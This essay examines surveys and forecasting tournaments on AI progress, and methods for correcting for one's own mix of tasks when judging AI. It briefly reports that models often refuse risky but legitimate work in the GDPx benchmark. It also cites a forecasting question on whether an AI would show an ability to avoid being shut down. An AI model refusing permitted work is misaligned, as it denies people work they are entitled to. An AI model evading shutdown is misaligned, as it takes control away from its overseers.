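Anthropic's staff and the public differ in so many ways that comparing them can't isolate the effect of their work. Comparing occupations comes closer to doing so. In its June 2026 Economic Index report, Anthropic (2026) describes a survey, launched in April, that asked Claude users how much of their work AI could do now and how much it would be able to do in 12 months. Over 35% predicted that it would be able to do most of their work by then.

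People in occupations more exposed to AI expected roughly the same increase as people in less exposed ones. With invented numbers, a programmer might expect a rise from 60% now to 72% next year, and a nurse from 20% to 32%. Anthropic called expectations about the pace of progress "strikingly consistent" across groups, as quoted by The Decoder.

If people's work strongly affected how fast they expected AI to improve, programmers should have predicted a larger increase than nurses, because AI has improved so much at code. They didn't, which is evidence against task mix as the explanation for the gap between Anthropic and the public. A more likely cause is something that distinguishes Anthropic's staff from Claude users in general, such as access to better models or a belief in rapid progress that led them to join the company.

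This conclusion is tentative. Equal increases in percentage points can reflect different expectations of progress, since going from 60% to 72% removes 30% of the work that AI can't yet do, while going from 20% to 32% removes only 15%. A small difference over one year could also become a large one by 2030. Every respondent had already chosen to use Claude, and a nurse who uses it may expect much faster progress than one who has never tried it.

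Comparing Anthropic's departments would be more informative. A recruiter and an engineer there have the same employer and can use the same models, so if only the engineer expected very fast progress, the difference in their work would be a plausible reason. Even this comparison is getting harder, because the departments' work is becoming more alike. According to Zhou, Anthropic's non-technical employees each used AI for coding about twice a month in August 2025 and 90 times a month in May 2026.

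### Better models and more recent experience

Staff may simply have used better AI than the public has. Eadicicco's *No one can agree on whether AI is the next big thing*, a CNN report from February 2026, cites a mid-2025 estimate by Menlo Ventures, an investor in Anthropic, that only 3% of AI users paid for it. Oren Etzioni, a former head of the Allen Institute for AI, compared free AI to an eager but inexperienced intern and paid AI to a seasoned one. But James Landay, of Stanford's institute for human-centred AI, saw no big difference, partly because companies keep moving advanced features into their free versions.

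The use of older or weaker models doesn't explain the survey's results very well. Suppose AI's time horizon doubles every four months, and free users always get a model a year behind the best. Their model's horizon will be an eighth as long, but it will grow just as fast. They should rate today's AI lower than staff do and expect a similar rate of improvement. The survey found roughly the reverse.

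The same goes for people who tried AI in 2024 and gave up. They might expect slow progress because they have seen none since, but they should also have a low opinion of what AI can do now. Such people surely exist, but if they explained most of the gap, the groups' ratings of current AI would probably have differed more, unless optimistic news reports offset the public's poor experiences.

### Inside knowledge

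Staff at AI companies also know about models that nobody outside can use. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, cites a November Axios report, based on more than two dozen sources, that many employees at Anthropic and OpenAI no longer think their most capable internal models can be safely released. Parekh also writes that one 36-hour research run in a laboratory might process 31 million tokens (pieces of text, often shorter than a word), compared with about 3 million for someone using a $200-a-month plan to its limit over the same time.

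Access to unreleased models would make staff better informed, so their higher expectations need not be a bias. It could also explain the survey's odd pattern, if staff judged current AI by public models but used what they knew about unreleased ones to predict the future. But seeing the next model early puts staff perhaps several months ahead, so it helps them much less with predictions about 2030.

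AI company staff have also seen what happens when a company reorganises its work around AI. In *How employment is changing at Anthropic*, Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026) found that by August AI agents were working six hours for every hour worked by an employee. Even non-technical staff would have needed half their working week to read everything their agents produced. An American office worker who asks a chatbot a few questions a day has not seen this kind of change.

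Yet Anthropic's experience may be a poor guide to other workplaces. The company can give its staff far more computing power than most employers could afford, and its staff are unusually good at using its product. Zhou reports that the agents spent 80% of their time waiting for a human to reply. A hospital or a school could get much less from the same agents, because people there have less time to supervise them and mistakes may do more harm.

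### Money and prior belief

Anthropic's staff stand to become very rich if AI succeeds, which gives them a reason to believe that it will. This could still bias their forecasts even though they and the public rate today's AI similarly. The value of their shares depends mostly on the future, and it is easier to be optimistic about AI in 2030 than about current AI, which anyone can test. Anthropic also designed and published the survey, though it notes that its employees' answers are not company forecasts.

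AI company staff's views on unemployment fit this explanation less well. Staff connected automation with unemployment about as strongly as the public did, whereas a person defending the company's interests might say that AI will do most office work without costing many people their jobs. Still, someone can sincerely worry about the harm AI might do while overestimating how soon it could happen.

People who already expected rapid progress were probably also keener to work at Anthropic. In that case, their beliefs led them to their tasks, rather than the other way round. Respondents took the survey only once, so it can't show which came first. Asking new employees the same questions before their first day and every few months afterwards would help.

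Prior attitudes seem to affect who uses AI. In the Public Record, about 6% of Americans used it every day for both work and personal life, and nearly two-thirds of them described themselves as early users of new technology, compared with 30% of the public. They were also less worried about every harm listed, which Anthropic thinks probably reflects the outlook of early adopters. *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* (Bick, Blandin and colleagues, 2026) found that within most occupations and tasks, fewer than half of workers used AI at all. Jobs therefore can't explain why people who do very similar work have very different experience of AI.

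Wilmers and colleagues followed the same employees over time and found that their output rose as they adopted new AI tools. Lasting enthusiasm for AI can't explain a change within the same person. But nobody has yet published a similar study of how people's expectations of AI change when their tasks do.

The gap between insiders and the public also predates the current models. *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence* (McClain, Kennedy and colleagues, 2025) reports Pew Research Center surveys in which AI experts were far more positive than the public, including about jobs. Pew surveyed the public in August 2024, before coding agents were in wide use, so staff's recent experience with agents can't fully explain the gap. The 2024 experts may already have had unusual tasks, though.

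### AI researchers on automating their own job

Earlier surveys found that AI researchers had a very different attitude towards their own work. In 2016 the research project AI Impacts surveyed 352 researchers who had published at leading machine learning conferences. Katja Grace and colleagues reported the results in *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* Some of the researchers predicted when machines could replace truck drivers, shop assistants, surgeons and AI researchers. They put AI researchers last, decades after surgeons.

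Simple overgeneralisation would have produced the opposite result. The researchers knew better than anyone how fast AI was improving, but they expected it to take other people's jobs first. They may have seen the hard parts of their own work and missed the hard parts of surgery, much as a novelist notices faults in AI prose that other readers miss. Or they may have reasoned that AI research would have to be automated late, because a machine that could do it would soon learn to do everything else. Patel now accepts much the same connection between automating AI research and automating other work, but expects AI to match the best AI researchers first.

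Anthropic's staff in 2026 sound far less confident that their jobs are safe than AI Impacts' respondents did in 2016, but the two surveys sampled different groups and asked different questions. AI Impacts surveyed researchers who had published conference papers, whereas Anthropic surveyed every department of one company. Anthropic asked how much of a person's current work AI could do, while AI Impacts asked when machines could take over the entire occupation.

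Asking about occupations rather than tasks can change a forecast by decades. In October 2023, AI Impacts surveyed 2,778 researchers and randomly varied how it described full automation. The combined forecast gave a 50% chance that machines would outperform people at every task by 2047, and the same chance that they would be able to take over every occupation by 2116. Occupations are made up of tasks, so the two dates should be nearly the same, yet they were 69 years apart.

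The researchers in that survey also gave at least an even chance that AI could download and fine-tune a language model on its own by 2028. They could imagine AI doing parts of their work within five years and still expect the whole job to last for decades. An Anthropic engineer who expects AI to do 80% of today's work by 2030 might also expect people to keep doing the other 20% for decades.

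## How well experts and forecasters predicted AI progress

Surveys like Anthropic's show how much people disagree about AI, but finding out who is right requires forecasts precise enough to check against what later happens. Since 2021, researchers have collected several sets of such forecasts from experts and from *superforecasters*, people with a record of accurate forecasts on many subjects.

The *Brier score* is a common way to score forecasts. If someone gives an event the probability *p*, they score (1 − *p*)² if it happens and *p*² if it doesn't, so 0 is perfect and 1 is the worst. Forecasters get their best expected score by giving the probability they actually believe. Someone who thinks an event has a 70% chance can expect an average score of 0.21 by saying 70%, 0.25 by saying 50% and 0.30 by saying 100%.

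### What forecasters expected in 2022

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how to make and score predictions, ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. It asked 169 superforecasters and experts in particular fields about AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics. Of the 172 questions, 38 now have answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* lists the probabilities that each group had given to what AI went on to achieve:

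| Outcome | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Experts and superforecasters both greatly underestimated AI progress, superforecasters more so. On the olympiad question, the superforecasters' forecast of 2.3% gets a Brier score of 0.95 and the experts' 8.6% gets 0.84, where lower is better. An uninformed guess of 50% would have scored 0.25.

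The domain experts were less wrong about AI than the superforecasters, but the evidence for their advantage is weaker than it appears from the table. If the four outcomes were unrelated, the experts' figures would imply a chance of about 1 in 500 that all four would happen, and the superforecasters' about 1 in 32,000. But a model that improves on one benchmark usually improves on others too, so the four results are closer to a single surprise than to four.

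An earlier experiment had a similar result. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) describes how the computer scientist Jacob Steinhardt tracked forecasts of AI benchmarks from 2021 to 2023. AI experts and superforecasters both guessed too low, and the actual scores fell at the extreme high end of what they had thought possible.

Participants in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament badly underestimated AI progress, but their own use of AI can't explain much of this. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, the tournament ran from June to October 2022. ChatGPT had not yet come out, so few participants can have had much experience of giving a language model their own work.

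### Did experts or superforecasters do better?

Across all 38 questions, superforecasters and experts answering within their own field were almost equally accurate. The best and worst groups of participants differed by only 0.18 standard deviations, which could easily be due to chance.

The experts' advantage on AI didn't carry over to climate technology, where both experts and superforecasters expected too much progress and the experts expected more. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024. The median superforecaster had predicted $4.50 and the median expert $3.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year. Superforecasters had predicted 0.32 million and experts 0.60 million.

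So the experts may have done better on AI only because specialists expect rapid progress in the technologies they study, and AI was the one that progressed rapidly. Two technologies are too few to be sure, but if this is right, an AI expert's higher forecast doesn't necessarily mean they know more about AI.

Educated members of the public did much worse than the superforecasters or experts, scoring about as well as a tournament participant at the 3rd percentile. But individual superforecasters and experts were no more accurate than two simple rules, one that assumed nothing would change and one that continued the current trend. The Forecasting Research Institute notes that many questions were about unlikely events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly. Assuming no change would have predicted AI's benchmark scores very poorly, so someone's overall accuracy in this tournament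 is weak evidence of how well they understood AI.

### Benchmark forecasts since 2024

Forecasters did better when predicting only one year ahead. *AI 2025 Forecasts* (Binksmith, Dean and Lifland, 2025) reports a survey that AI Digest, a project that explains AI developments, ran from 30 November 2024 to 20 January 2025. The 421 respondents came mostly through X and a newsletter. Nearly three-quarters had some professional or academic experience of AI, and half expected that by 2030 machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people.

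Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* compares their median forecasts with what happened by the end of 2025:

| | Starting value | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine learning research; human experts score 1) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing software) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity contests) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
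| OSWorld (using a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |

The forecasts were too low on Cybench, somewhat low on OSWorld, somewhat high on SWE-bench Verified and almost exact on the other two.

The FrontierMath forecast was partly lucky. While the survey was open, OpenAI announced its o3 model, which raised the best score from 2% to about 24%. The median forecast made before the announcement was around 30% below the eventual result, and the median made afterwards was about 10% above it. The combined forecast was nearly perfect because it mixed people who expected too little with people who had overreacted to o3. One impressive result in mathematics had changed people's forecasts too much, which is a reason for caution about anyone who, like Patel, revised their expectations after the results of autumn 2026.

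Forecasts that reached into 2026 were again too low. The Forecasting Research Institute has surveyed its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel roughly once a month since June 2025. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes the first three surveys, which 339 experts, 60 superforecasters and 1,400 members of the public took part in. The median expert expected AI to reach 75% on FrontierMath by 2030, and the median member of the public expected 50%. By September 2026, GPT-6 Astra scored nearly perfectly even on the benchmark's hardest tier, which the forecast question didn't cover.

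In the panel's second survey, experts estimated the chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize Problem. Their median answers were 10% by 2027, 20% by 2030 and 60% by 2040 (Forecasting Research Institute, *Wave 2*, 2025). The survey closed on 15 September 2025, and OpenAI announced its Navier–Stokes proof less than a year later.

Some panelists gave low answers because of the prize's rules. At least two years must pass between the publication of a solution and the award, so several thought a date of 2027 was nearly impossible however good AI became. Others doubted AI's ability. One expert wrote that AI could apply known techniques but didn't seem capable of the creative mathematics such a problem would need. That may have been true of AI in 2025. If Patel is right that AI later succeeded through persistence and by connecting existing ideas, the expert was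 wrong about what the problem required.

Many panelists with high forecasts cited a January 2025 statement by the head of Google DeepMind that the company and a team of mathematicians were close to solving one of the problems. Panelists with low forecasts mostly didn't mention the statement or dismissed it as corporate talk. The two groups disagreed about how far to trust a company's account of its own work, which nobody could have settled by using a chatbot.

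In the eighth survey, from April and May 2026, panelists predicted the length of the longest software task that an AI could complete with 80% reliability by the end of the year. The best model at the start of the survey managed 1.5 hours, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026). The median forecast was 3.4 hours among experts, 3.5 among superforecasters and 3 among the public. On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR measured 3.1 hours for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model.

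The panel's forecast of growth from 1.5 to 3.4 hours in just over eight months implies a doubling about every seven months, which is close to the average since 2019. If the panel had used the faster recent trend, a doubling every four months, it would have predicted more than six hours. The experts' mistake may have come mainly from which years they used to work out the trend.

### Revenue, adoption and work

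If forecasters judged AI by a narrow set of tasks, they might underestimate progress on benchmarks but overestimate adoption. Someone who gives AI only easy tasks sees little improvement, and so might expect benchmark scores to rise slowly. If they also assume that everyone uses AI as often as they do, they might overestimate how quickly other workplaces will adopt it.

Forecasts in AI Digest's survey were about right for benchmarks but far too low for revenue. The median respondent expected the combined annualized revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI (one month's revenue times 12) to reach $16 billion by the end of 2025, but it reached $30.4 billion.

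Part of that error came from the starting figure in the survey. The survey gave starting revenue as $4.7 billion, based on an OpenAI figure from August 2024, but the total by the end of that year was about $6.4 billion. A forecast of $16 billion is 3.4 times the figure forecasters saw. The same growth from $6.4 billion gives $21.8 billion, which removes about 40% of the error but still leaves forecasters almost $9 billion short.

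People were also too sure of themselves about revenue. Respondents could give a range that they thought had an 80% chance of containing the answer. For the five benchmarks, between 70% and 87% of the ranges did contain it, but for revenue only 58% did. (One surprise catches everybody at once, so a single question isn't much of a test of overconfidence.)

Revenue is an imperfect measure of adoption, because a few programmers running agents all day can spend more than millions of people asking for recipes. Revenue could therefore have grown fivefold while most workplaces changed little. But these forecasters expected AI to transform the world soon, and they still underestimated how much customers would pay for it.

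Respondents overestimated how much the public would worry about technology. The median respondent thought 2% of Americans would name computers or advancing technology as the country's most important problem by the end of 2025, and the real figure was about 0.6%. Epoch AI compares this to the common complaint that technologists overestimate the importance of their technology. It is the survey's best example of people projecting their own concerns onto everyone else, although it concerns public attention to technology rather than what AI can do.

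Most forecasts of AI adoption can't be scored yet. The median expert on the panel expected generative AI to assist with 18% of American working hours by 2030. Scoring this forecast will be awkward because panelists saw a starting figure of 2%, which the researchers who produced it later revised to between 1.6% and 6.6%. An expert who expected use to grow ninefold would forecast 18% from a 2% start, but 37% from 4.1%, the middle of the new range. If the forecast turns out too low, the cause may be the starting figure rather than the expert's view of AI.

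The panel's fourth survey included questions on hiring at technology companies, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, but nobody has yet published scores for those forecasts either. The AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* introduces a new edition of the AI Digest survey, which covers benchmarks, revenue, public opinion and how much AI helps people with their work. Those questions run to the end of the year.

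Some published track records can't show whether forecasters tend to overestimate or underestimate AI progress. The investors behind the annual State of AI Report graded 69 of their own predictions from 2018 to 2025 and counted 33 hits, 13 partial hits and 23 misses. A prediction that something will happen within a year can usually fail only if it doesn't happen, and developments the investors never thought to predict don't count as misses. A list like this may therefore make forecasters look more prone to overestimating AI than they are.

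### How one forecaster explained her misses

Ajeya Cotra, who studies AI forecasting and now works at METR, came third among the 421 people in AI Digest's 2025 survey. Reviewing her answers on her blog, Planned Obsolescence, she found that she had been too optimistic on nearly every benchmark except FrontierMath, where o3's jump came about a week after she answered. She had predicted about $17 billion in revenue, but the actual figure was $30.5 billion. She called this pattern "the reverse of the conventional wisdom", which holds that people underestimate benchmarks and overestimate usefulness.

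At first she thought she had misread the revenue question as asking for the whole year's total, which did come to about $17 billion. Then she realised she must have multiplied the starting figure by a growth rate, so the misreading wouldn't have mattered. Her best guess was that the starting figure had been too low.

In new predictions on 14 January 2026, Cotra gave a median forecast of 24 hours for the longest 50% time horizon at the end of the year. The longest at the time was just under five hours, for Claude Opus 4.5. Within weeks, Opus 4.6 was measured at about 12 hours. In Planned Obsolescence's *I underestimated AI capabilities again* (2026), she says her forecast already feels much too conservative, and guesses that the true figure at the end of the year will be over 100 hours.

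She had started from the trend since 2019, in which horizons doubled a little less than twice a year, and raised the result only slightly to allow for faster recent growth. The panel's experts seem to have relied on the same slow trend a few months later.

The 12-hour measurement doesn't prove much on its own. Its 95% confidence interval runs from 5.3 hours, which would be hardly any improvement on Opus 4.5, to 66 hours, well beyond the 40 that Cotra had treated as a high outcome for December. METR had too few hard tasks left to narrow that range. Cotra relied more on the results for individual tasks. Of 19 tasks that would take a person over eight hours, Opus 4.6 solved 14 at least some of the time.

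She attributed her errors to a misleading starting figure, too much weight on an old trend and a benchmark that was running out of difficult tasks. None of these has to do with what she used AI for. But people don't always know why they were wrong, and someone whose job is evaluating AI on software may not notice that this is unusual.

But she applied her new estimate only to the kind of software tasks METR uses, and she still thought AI was worse than human researchers at research judgement and creativity. Another forecaster, in Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*, also found that several models in a row beat expectations, and likewise limited the conclusion to software whose results are easy to check.

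Cotra's January predictions also covered several kinds of work, so they are a small test of whether her errors differ between fields. For each kind, she named one thing AI could probably do by the end of 2026 and one it probably couldn't, with about 80% confidence. She expected AI to organise a child's birthday party but not a wedding for 100 guests, and to make a passable four-minute video but not a festival-quality short film. In mathematics, she expected it to solve the hardest problem at that year's olympiad but not to write, from scratch, a paper fit for a top journal. The proofs of autumn 2026 almost certainly exceeded what she expected in mathematics. If AI still can't organise the wedding or make the film at the end of December, her errors will have been largest in mathematics, where a computer can check the answer.

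### Forecasters' own work and their accuracy

No study appears to have tested the task-mix claim directly, by recording what forecasters use AI for and checking whether those uses predict their errors. None has linked forecasters' occupations to their accuracy on AI either, beyond comparing domain experts with superforecasters. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* says the field still needs to find out which types of forecaster best predict AI progress.

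The closest evidence comes from the expert panel, which includes 76 computer scientists, 76 people who work in the AI industry, 68 economists and 119 policy researchers. Murphy and colleagues found that the differences between these groups' forecasts were small and rarely statistically significant, even though individual experts disagreed widely. For example, when forecasting the share of working hours that AI will assist with by 2030, a quarter of the experts said 9% or less and a quarter said 30% or more.

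This counts against the task-mix claim, since an AI engineer and an economist presumably see AI do different work. But occupation is a rough measure of what people use AI for. An economist might spend all day writing code with an agent, while a manager at an AI company might mostly use a chatbot for emails. The panel also gave everyone the same background figures and offered prizes for accuracy, which both encourage people to look beyond their own experience.

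Experts expected somewhat faster progress than the public. A randomly chosen expert would have a faster forecast than a randomly chosen member of the public about 58% of the time. Murphy and colleagues also compared members of the public who had forecast accurately in other studies with those who hadn't, and neither group consistently expected more progress from AI.

Beliefs about the long run didn't predict accuracy either. In AI Digest's survey, people who expected machines to surpass humans at everything by 2030 made higher benchmark forecasts than people who expected it later. The second group's forecasts were very slightly more accurate, but the difference could easily be due to chance.

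Part of that survey is relevant to how AI specialists judge fields other than their own. Respondents estimated the chance that OpenAI would raise its official risk ratings for its models during 2025. They gave 65% for the ability to act autonomously and 60% for cybersecurity, both closely related to programming, but only 30% for helping to create biological, chemical or nuclear weapons. All three ratings went up. If people who know AI mainly through code expected similar progress everywhere, their estimate for weapons should have been too high, but it was too low. Epoch AI mentions another study in which biology experts and superforecasters also drastically underestimated how much AI could help people with biology. The biology experts, like the consultants with GPT-4, misjudged AI in the field they knew best.

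The Forecasting Research Institute plans to compare the accuracy of its expert groups as more of the panel's questions reach their dates. That will work for questions about benchmark scores and electricity use, but some questions have no outside measure and depend on what panelists say later. For example, the question about artificial general intelligence asks when more than half of panelists will agree that it exists. A forecaster can do well on it by predicting colleagues' opinions, so a mistaken view of AI shared by the whole panel won't show in the scores. Such questions are also easy to misreport. In the comments on *Introducing LEAP*, readers objected that the institute had presented a forecast of panelists' later answers as if it were a forecast of AI progress, and the institute revised the report.

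### Differences in general outlook

People may also disagree about AI because they have different ideas of how the world works. The Forecasting Research Institute examined this in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (2024), for which 22 people with opposing views worked together for eight weeks in spring 2023. The 11 sceptics were nine superforecasters and two domain experts. The 11 "concerned" participants were all domain experts, referred by staff at the project's funder, Open Philanthropy, and others in the effective altruism movement.

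The concerned and sceptical groups disagreed about the chance that AI would cause human extinction or an unrecoverable collapse by 2100. During the project, the concerned group's median estimate fell from 25% to 20%, and the sceptics' rose from 0.10% to 0.12%. Misunderstanding can't have been the main cause of the disagreement, because the median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, the median concerned participant spent 31, and each side could summarise the other's arguments well.

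Participants looked for *cruxes*, questions with an answer by 2030 that would do most to change their minds about 2100. A crux can be expected to bring two people closer only if they disagree about its answer. Here is an invented example:

| | Chance that the event happens by 2030 | Estimated risk if it does | Estimated risk if it doesn't | Risk estimate now |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concerned person | 60% | 30% | 17.5% | 25% |
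| Sceptic | 20% | 3% | 0.5% | 1% |

Their estimates are 24 points apart now, and will be 27 points apart if the event happens and 17 if it doesn't. An observer who gives the event a 40% chance should expect an average gap of 0.4 × 27 + 0.6 × 17 = 21 points, an improvement of three. If everyone agreed on the chance of the event, the expected gap would stay at 24.

If the two sides disagreed because they had seen AI do different things, they should also have expected different things by 2030, and finding out who was right should bring them much closer. One of the best cruxes was whether METR, then called ARC Evals, would find that an AI had dangerous abilities such as avoiding being shut down. Learning the answer would be expected to reduce the gap between a typical pair of participants from 22.7 points to 21.5, or about 5%.

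The institute traced more of the disagreement to general outlook. Sceptics tended to start from the idea that the world usually changes slowly, and they distrusted theoretical arguments with many steps. The concerned group gave such arguments more weight and started from the idea that less intelligent species often die out when a more intelligent one arrives, as large mammals did on most continents after humans came.

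This is only partly an alternative to the task-mix claim, because the project was about catastrophe, and people who agree on how fast AI is improving can still disagree about whether it will cause one. But one of the long-run differences was about progress, specifically how soon AI would far exceed humans in every relevant field. The institute also chose participants because they disagreed strongly, so they don't represent forecasters in general.

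In the 2022 tournament, superforecasters expected less progress than domain experts did in AI, hydrogen and carbon capture. This made them less accurate on AI but more accurate on hydrogen and carbon capture. A general belief that things change slowly would explain why they expected less in all three fields, but task mix can't. Accuracy on the tournament's short-term questions had no clear relationship with people's estimates of long-term risk, so accurate benchmark forecasts don't show that someone is also right about the risks by 2100.

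Between the panel's first survey in 2025 and its eighth in 2026, superforecasters raised their estimates of AI's impact on society by 2040 about twice as much as experts did. In the eighth survey, the median superforecaster expected AI to complete eight-hour software tasks 80% of the time by 2028, two years earlier than the median expert did.

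## Ways to correct for one's own task mix

People who suspect their work skews their view of AI can reweight their experience, use results from tests of other work, retest AI on the same tasks over time, or ask people who use it for something else. Nobody appears to have tested whether these methods make people's judgement of AI progress more accurate, so the case for the methods rests on arithmetic and evidence from related problems.

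### Choosing a reference mix and reweighting

Reweighting takes four steps:

1. Write down a question that names the kind of work and the dates. "Is AI improving fast?" doesn't fix a reference mix, but "How much more office work can AI do than a year ago?" does.
2. List the kinds of task the question covers and estimate each one's share.
3. Estimate how much AI has improved at each kind of task.
4. Multiply each gain by its share and add up the results.

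Each kind of task's share can be measured by hours or by number of tasks, and the results can differ widely. If an office worker writes 30 emails in an hour and spends the other seven hours of the day on one budget, emails are 97% of the tasks but only 12.5% of the time. Hours are more useful for judging how much work AI could take over, and task counts for judging how often it gives a good answer. People may lean towards counting tasks without noticing, as the households in the grocery study seemed to do.

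The programmer in the worked example can reweight without help because they have done some writing and advice as well as coding. Weighting the three gains by the reference shares of 10%, 40% and 50% changes the estimate from 33.5 points to the correct 10.5.

However, reweighting makes the estimate noisier. Suppose the programmer has tried 100 tasks, 80 of them coding and 10 each of writing and advice, and AI succeeds at about half of each kind. The success rate across all 100 has a standard error of 5 points, which is how far chance typically moves it. After reweighting, 90% of the weight falls on the 20 writing and advice tasks, and the standard error doubles to 10 points.

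The novelist has a bigger problem, because they have never used AI for code and so have no coding result to reweight. Suppose they want to estimate AI's average gain for a firm whose work is 50% coding, 30% writing and 20% advice. They know that AI gained 10 points in writing and 5 in advice, which add 3 points and 1 point to the average. If they leave out coding and scale up the other two shares to total 100%, they get 8 points. The true average is 24, and their original impression was 9, so reweighting has made their estimate slightly worse.

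The novelist has to borrow a figure for coding. The correct figure is 40 points, which gives 4 + 0.5 × 40 = 24. If the borrowed figure is off by 10 points, the answer will be off by 5. With the original reference mix, where coding is only 10%, the same error would change the answer by just 1 point, so a rough figure would do.

Gans proposes that AI providers report performance by task category, so that organisations can reweight the results for their own use. Someone judging AI progress in general could weight the same figures differently. Artificial Analysis' *Capability Indexes Methodology* describes a version of this that already exists for fields such as law, healthcare and finance. Each field has its own index, which weights each capability by how often it appears in that field's real tasks.

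Figures by category can still mislead if the categories are too broad, as "coding" was for Karpathy's work on nanochat.

### Borrowing results from wider tests

People who want a figure for a kind of work they never do may find one in GDPval or the Remote Labor Index, which both cover many kinds of work. They should use the result for that kind of work, not the overall average, and estimate progress by comparing an older and a newer model on the same version of the test. They should also check that the test's tasks resemble the work in question, because GPT-5.5 did very well on GDPval but failed most of the freelance projects in the Remote Labor Index.

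Every composite index, which combines many benchmarks into one number, has a task mix of its own, so it can be less accurate than a person's own estimate. Suppose an index gives coding, writing and advice equal weight. With the gains from the worked example, it would rise by 18.3 points, which is 7.8 points too high for everyday use. The novelist's own estimate was 1.5 points too low.

Artificial Analysis publishes the weights behind its Intelligence Index. Its *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* gives 25% each to knowledge work, coding, science and general tests. Raschka's *AA Intelligence Index* explains that the coding share comes from just two benchmarks, FrontierCode 2.0 (15%) and Terminal-Bench 4.0 (10%). Only 4.2% of ChatGPT messages in mid-2025 were about programming, so coding's weight in the index is about six times its share of ChatGPT messages.

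The Epoch Capabilities Index gives each model a single score without using such a list of percentages. It estimates each benchmark's difficulty from the results of models tested on several benchmarks, then finds the score that best fits all of a model's results. Epoch AI's *Included benchmarks* lists 59 benchmarks. Of the 13 that Epoch runs itself, eight test mathematics or programming, and four of those eight are versions of FrontierMath.

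Someone who cares about one field can do better with a score for that field than with an overall score. In *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, Lee gave Astra an overall score of 166 on Epoch's index and Claude Fable 5.1 a score of 164. Astra set a record of 170 on mathematics benchmarks but scored 164 on software engineering, where Fable 5.1 scored 167. A programmer who chose the overall leader would therefore have picked the model that scored lower on software engineering. When Epoch AI launched the index, it planned to let users select their own benchmarks (*Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*).

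The mix of tasks in an index also changes over time. In June 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) gave 20% of its index to its own version of GDPval, which version 5 of the index no longer includes. Le Recul's *GPT-6 Astra vs Fable 5.1* (2026), a comparison on a small French website, reports that Fable 5.1 led Astra by 66 to 61 on an outdated version of the index, but that both scored 53 on the version current that September. A reader who compared the 66 with the 53 would wrongly conclude that Fable 5.1 had got worse.

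Even scores from one version can be hard to interpret. Globaia explains that Epoch's scale is arbitrary, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet fixed at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. Fable 5.2 scored 174 (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026, in *The Epoch Brief*), five points above the previous record, but those five points don't correspond to any particular amount of extra work. Epoch AI's *FAQ* also warns that companies can optimise their models for particular benchmarks, which would make the index overestimate those models.

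### A benchmark with a deliberate skew

The research firm SemiAnalysis deliberately chose an unrepresentative mix of tasks for its benchmark GDPx. The 206 tasks come from 11 fields, including chip design, cybersecurity and quantitative trading, but none come from government or property. Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) argue in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* that selecting fields by their share of the economy is a mistake, because the most capable models will matter far more in some fields than in others.

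That is a good argument for deciding which model to use for difficult, valuable work, but a poor one for judging how much AI has changed the average job. Even for their own question, Kan and colleagues offer two rankings and say either could be called correct. The main one counts a model's refusals to do risky work as failures. The other leaves out cybersecurity, biology and alignment, where refusals are common, and gives partial credit for unfinished work.

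Kan and colleagues also use a task-mix argument to dismiss people who disagree with them. Many X users had praised Google's Gemini 4 Neon and criticised GPT-6.2 Astra, though Neon scored 10.1% on GDPx and Astra scored 19.3%. Kan and colleagues think most influencers on X don't work on hard enough problems to see Astra's advantage. They may be right, but they give no evidence of what those people use AI for. If Neon really is as good as Astra at easier work and more pleasant to use, people who mostly do easier work are right to prefer it for themselves.

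### Keeping a fixed set of one's own tasks

People often judge a new model by giving it new tasks and comparing the results with what they remember of the old one. The model, the tasks and the person's standards may all have changed. A fixed set of tasks removes most of that confusion:

1. Choose a dozen or so tasks from recent work and save every file and instruction they need. Include some that AI fails.
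2. For each task, write down what an acceptable result must contain before looking at any AI answers.
3. Give the old and new models identical instructions, and save what they produce.
4. Ask a colleague to remove the models' names and shuffle the answers.
5. Grade all the answers in one session, then find out which model produced each.

Removing the names matters because, as Morabito and colleagues found, what people have read about a model still affects their opinion after they have used it. Even without the names, regular users may recognise a model by its style.

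Grading the old answers again guards against a change in the grader's standards. In *Eight reports, one bar*, Tim Schipper (2026) describes judging eight reports for an AI safety contest in September 2026, seven in one long evening and the eighth the next day. A script for checking the marks showed that his standard had dropped by three-quarters of a level. If a grader's standard can slip that far in two days, it could slip further in the six months between two models, and the grader would then mistake their own leniency for progress.

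The set also needs tasks hard enough to show differences between models. In *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*, Mowshowitz (2026) thinks the new model isn't noticeably better than Claude Opus 5.5 for most household uses, but recommends it for long or difficult tasks. A test made up of recipes and emails would therefore show almost no difference between them.

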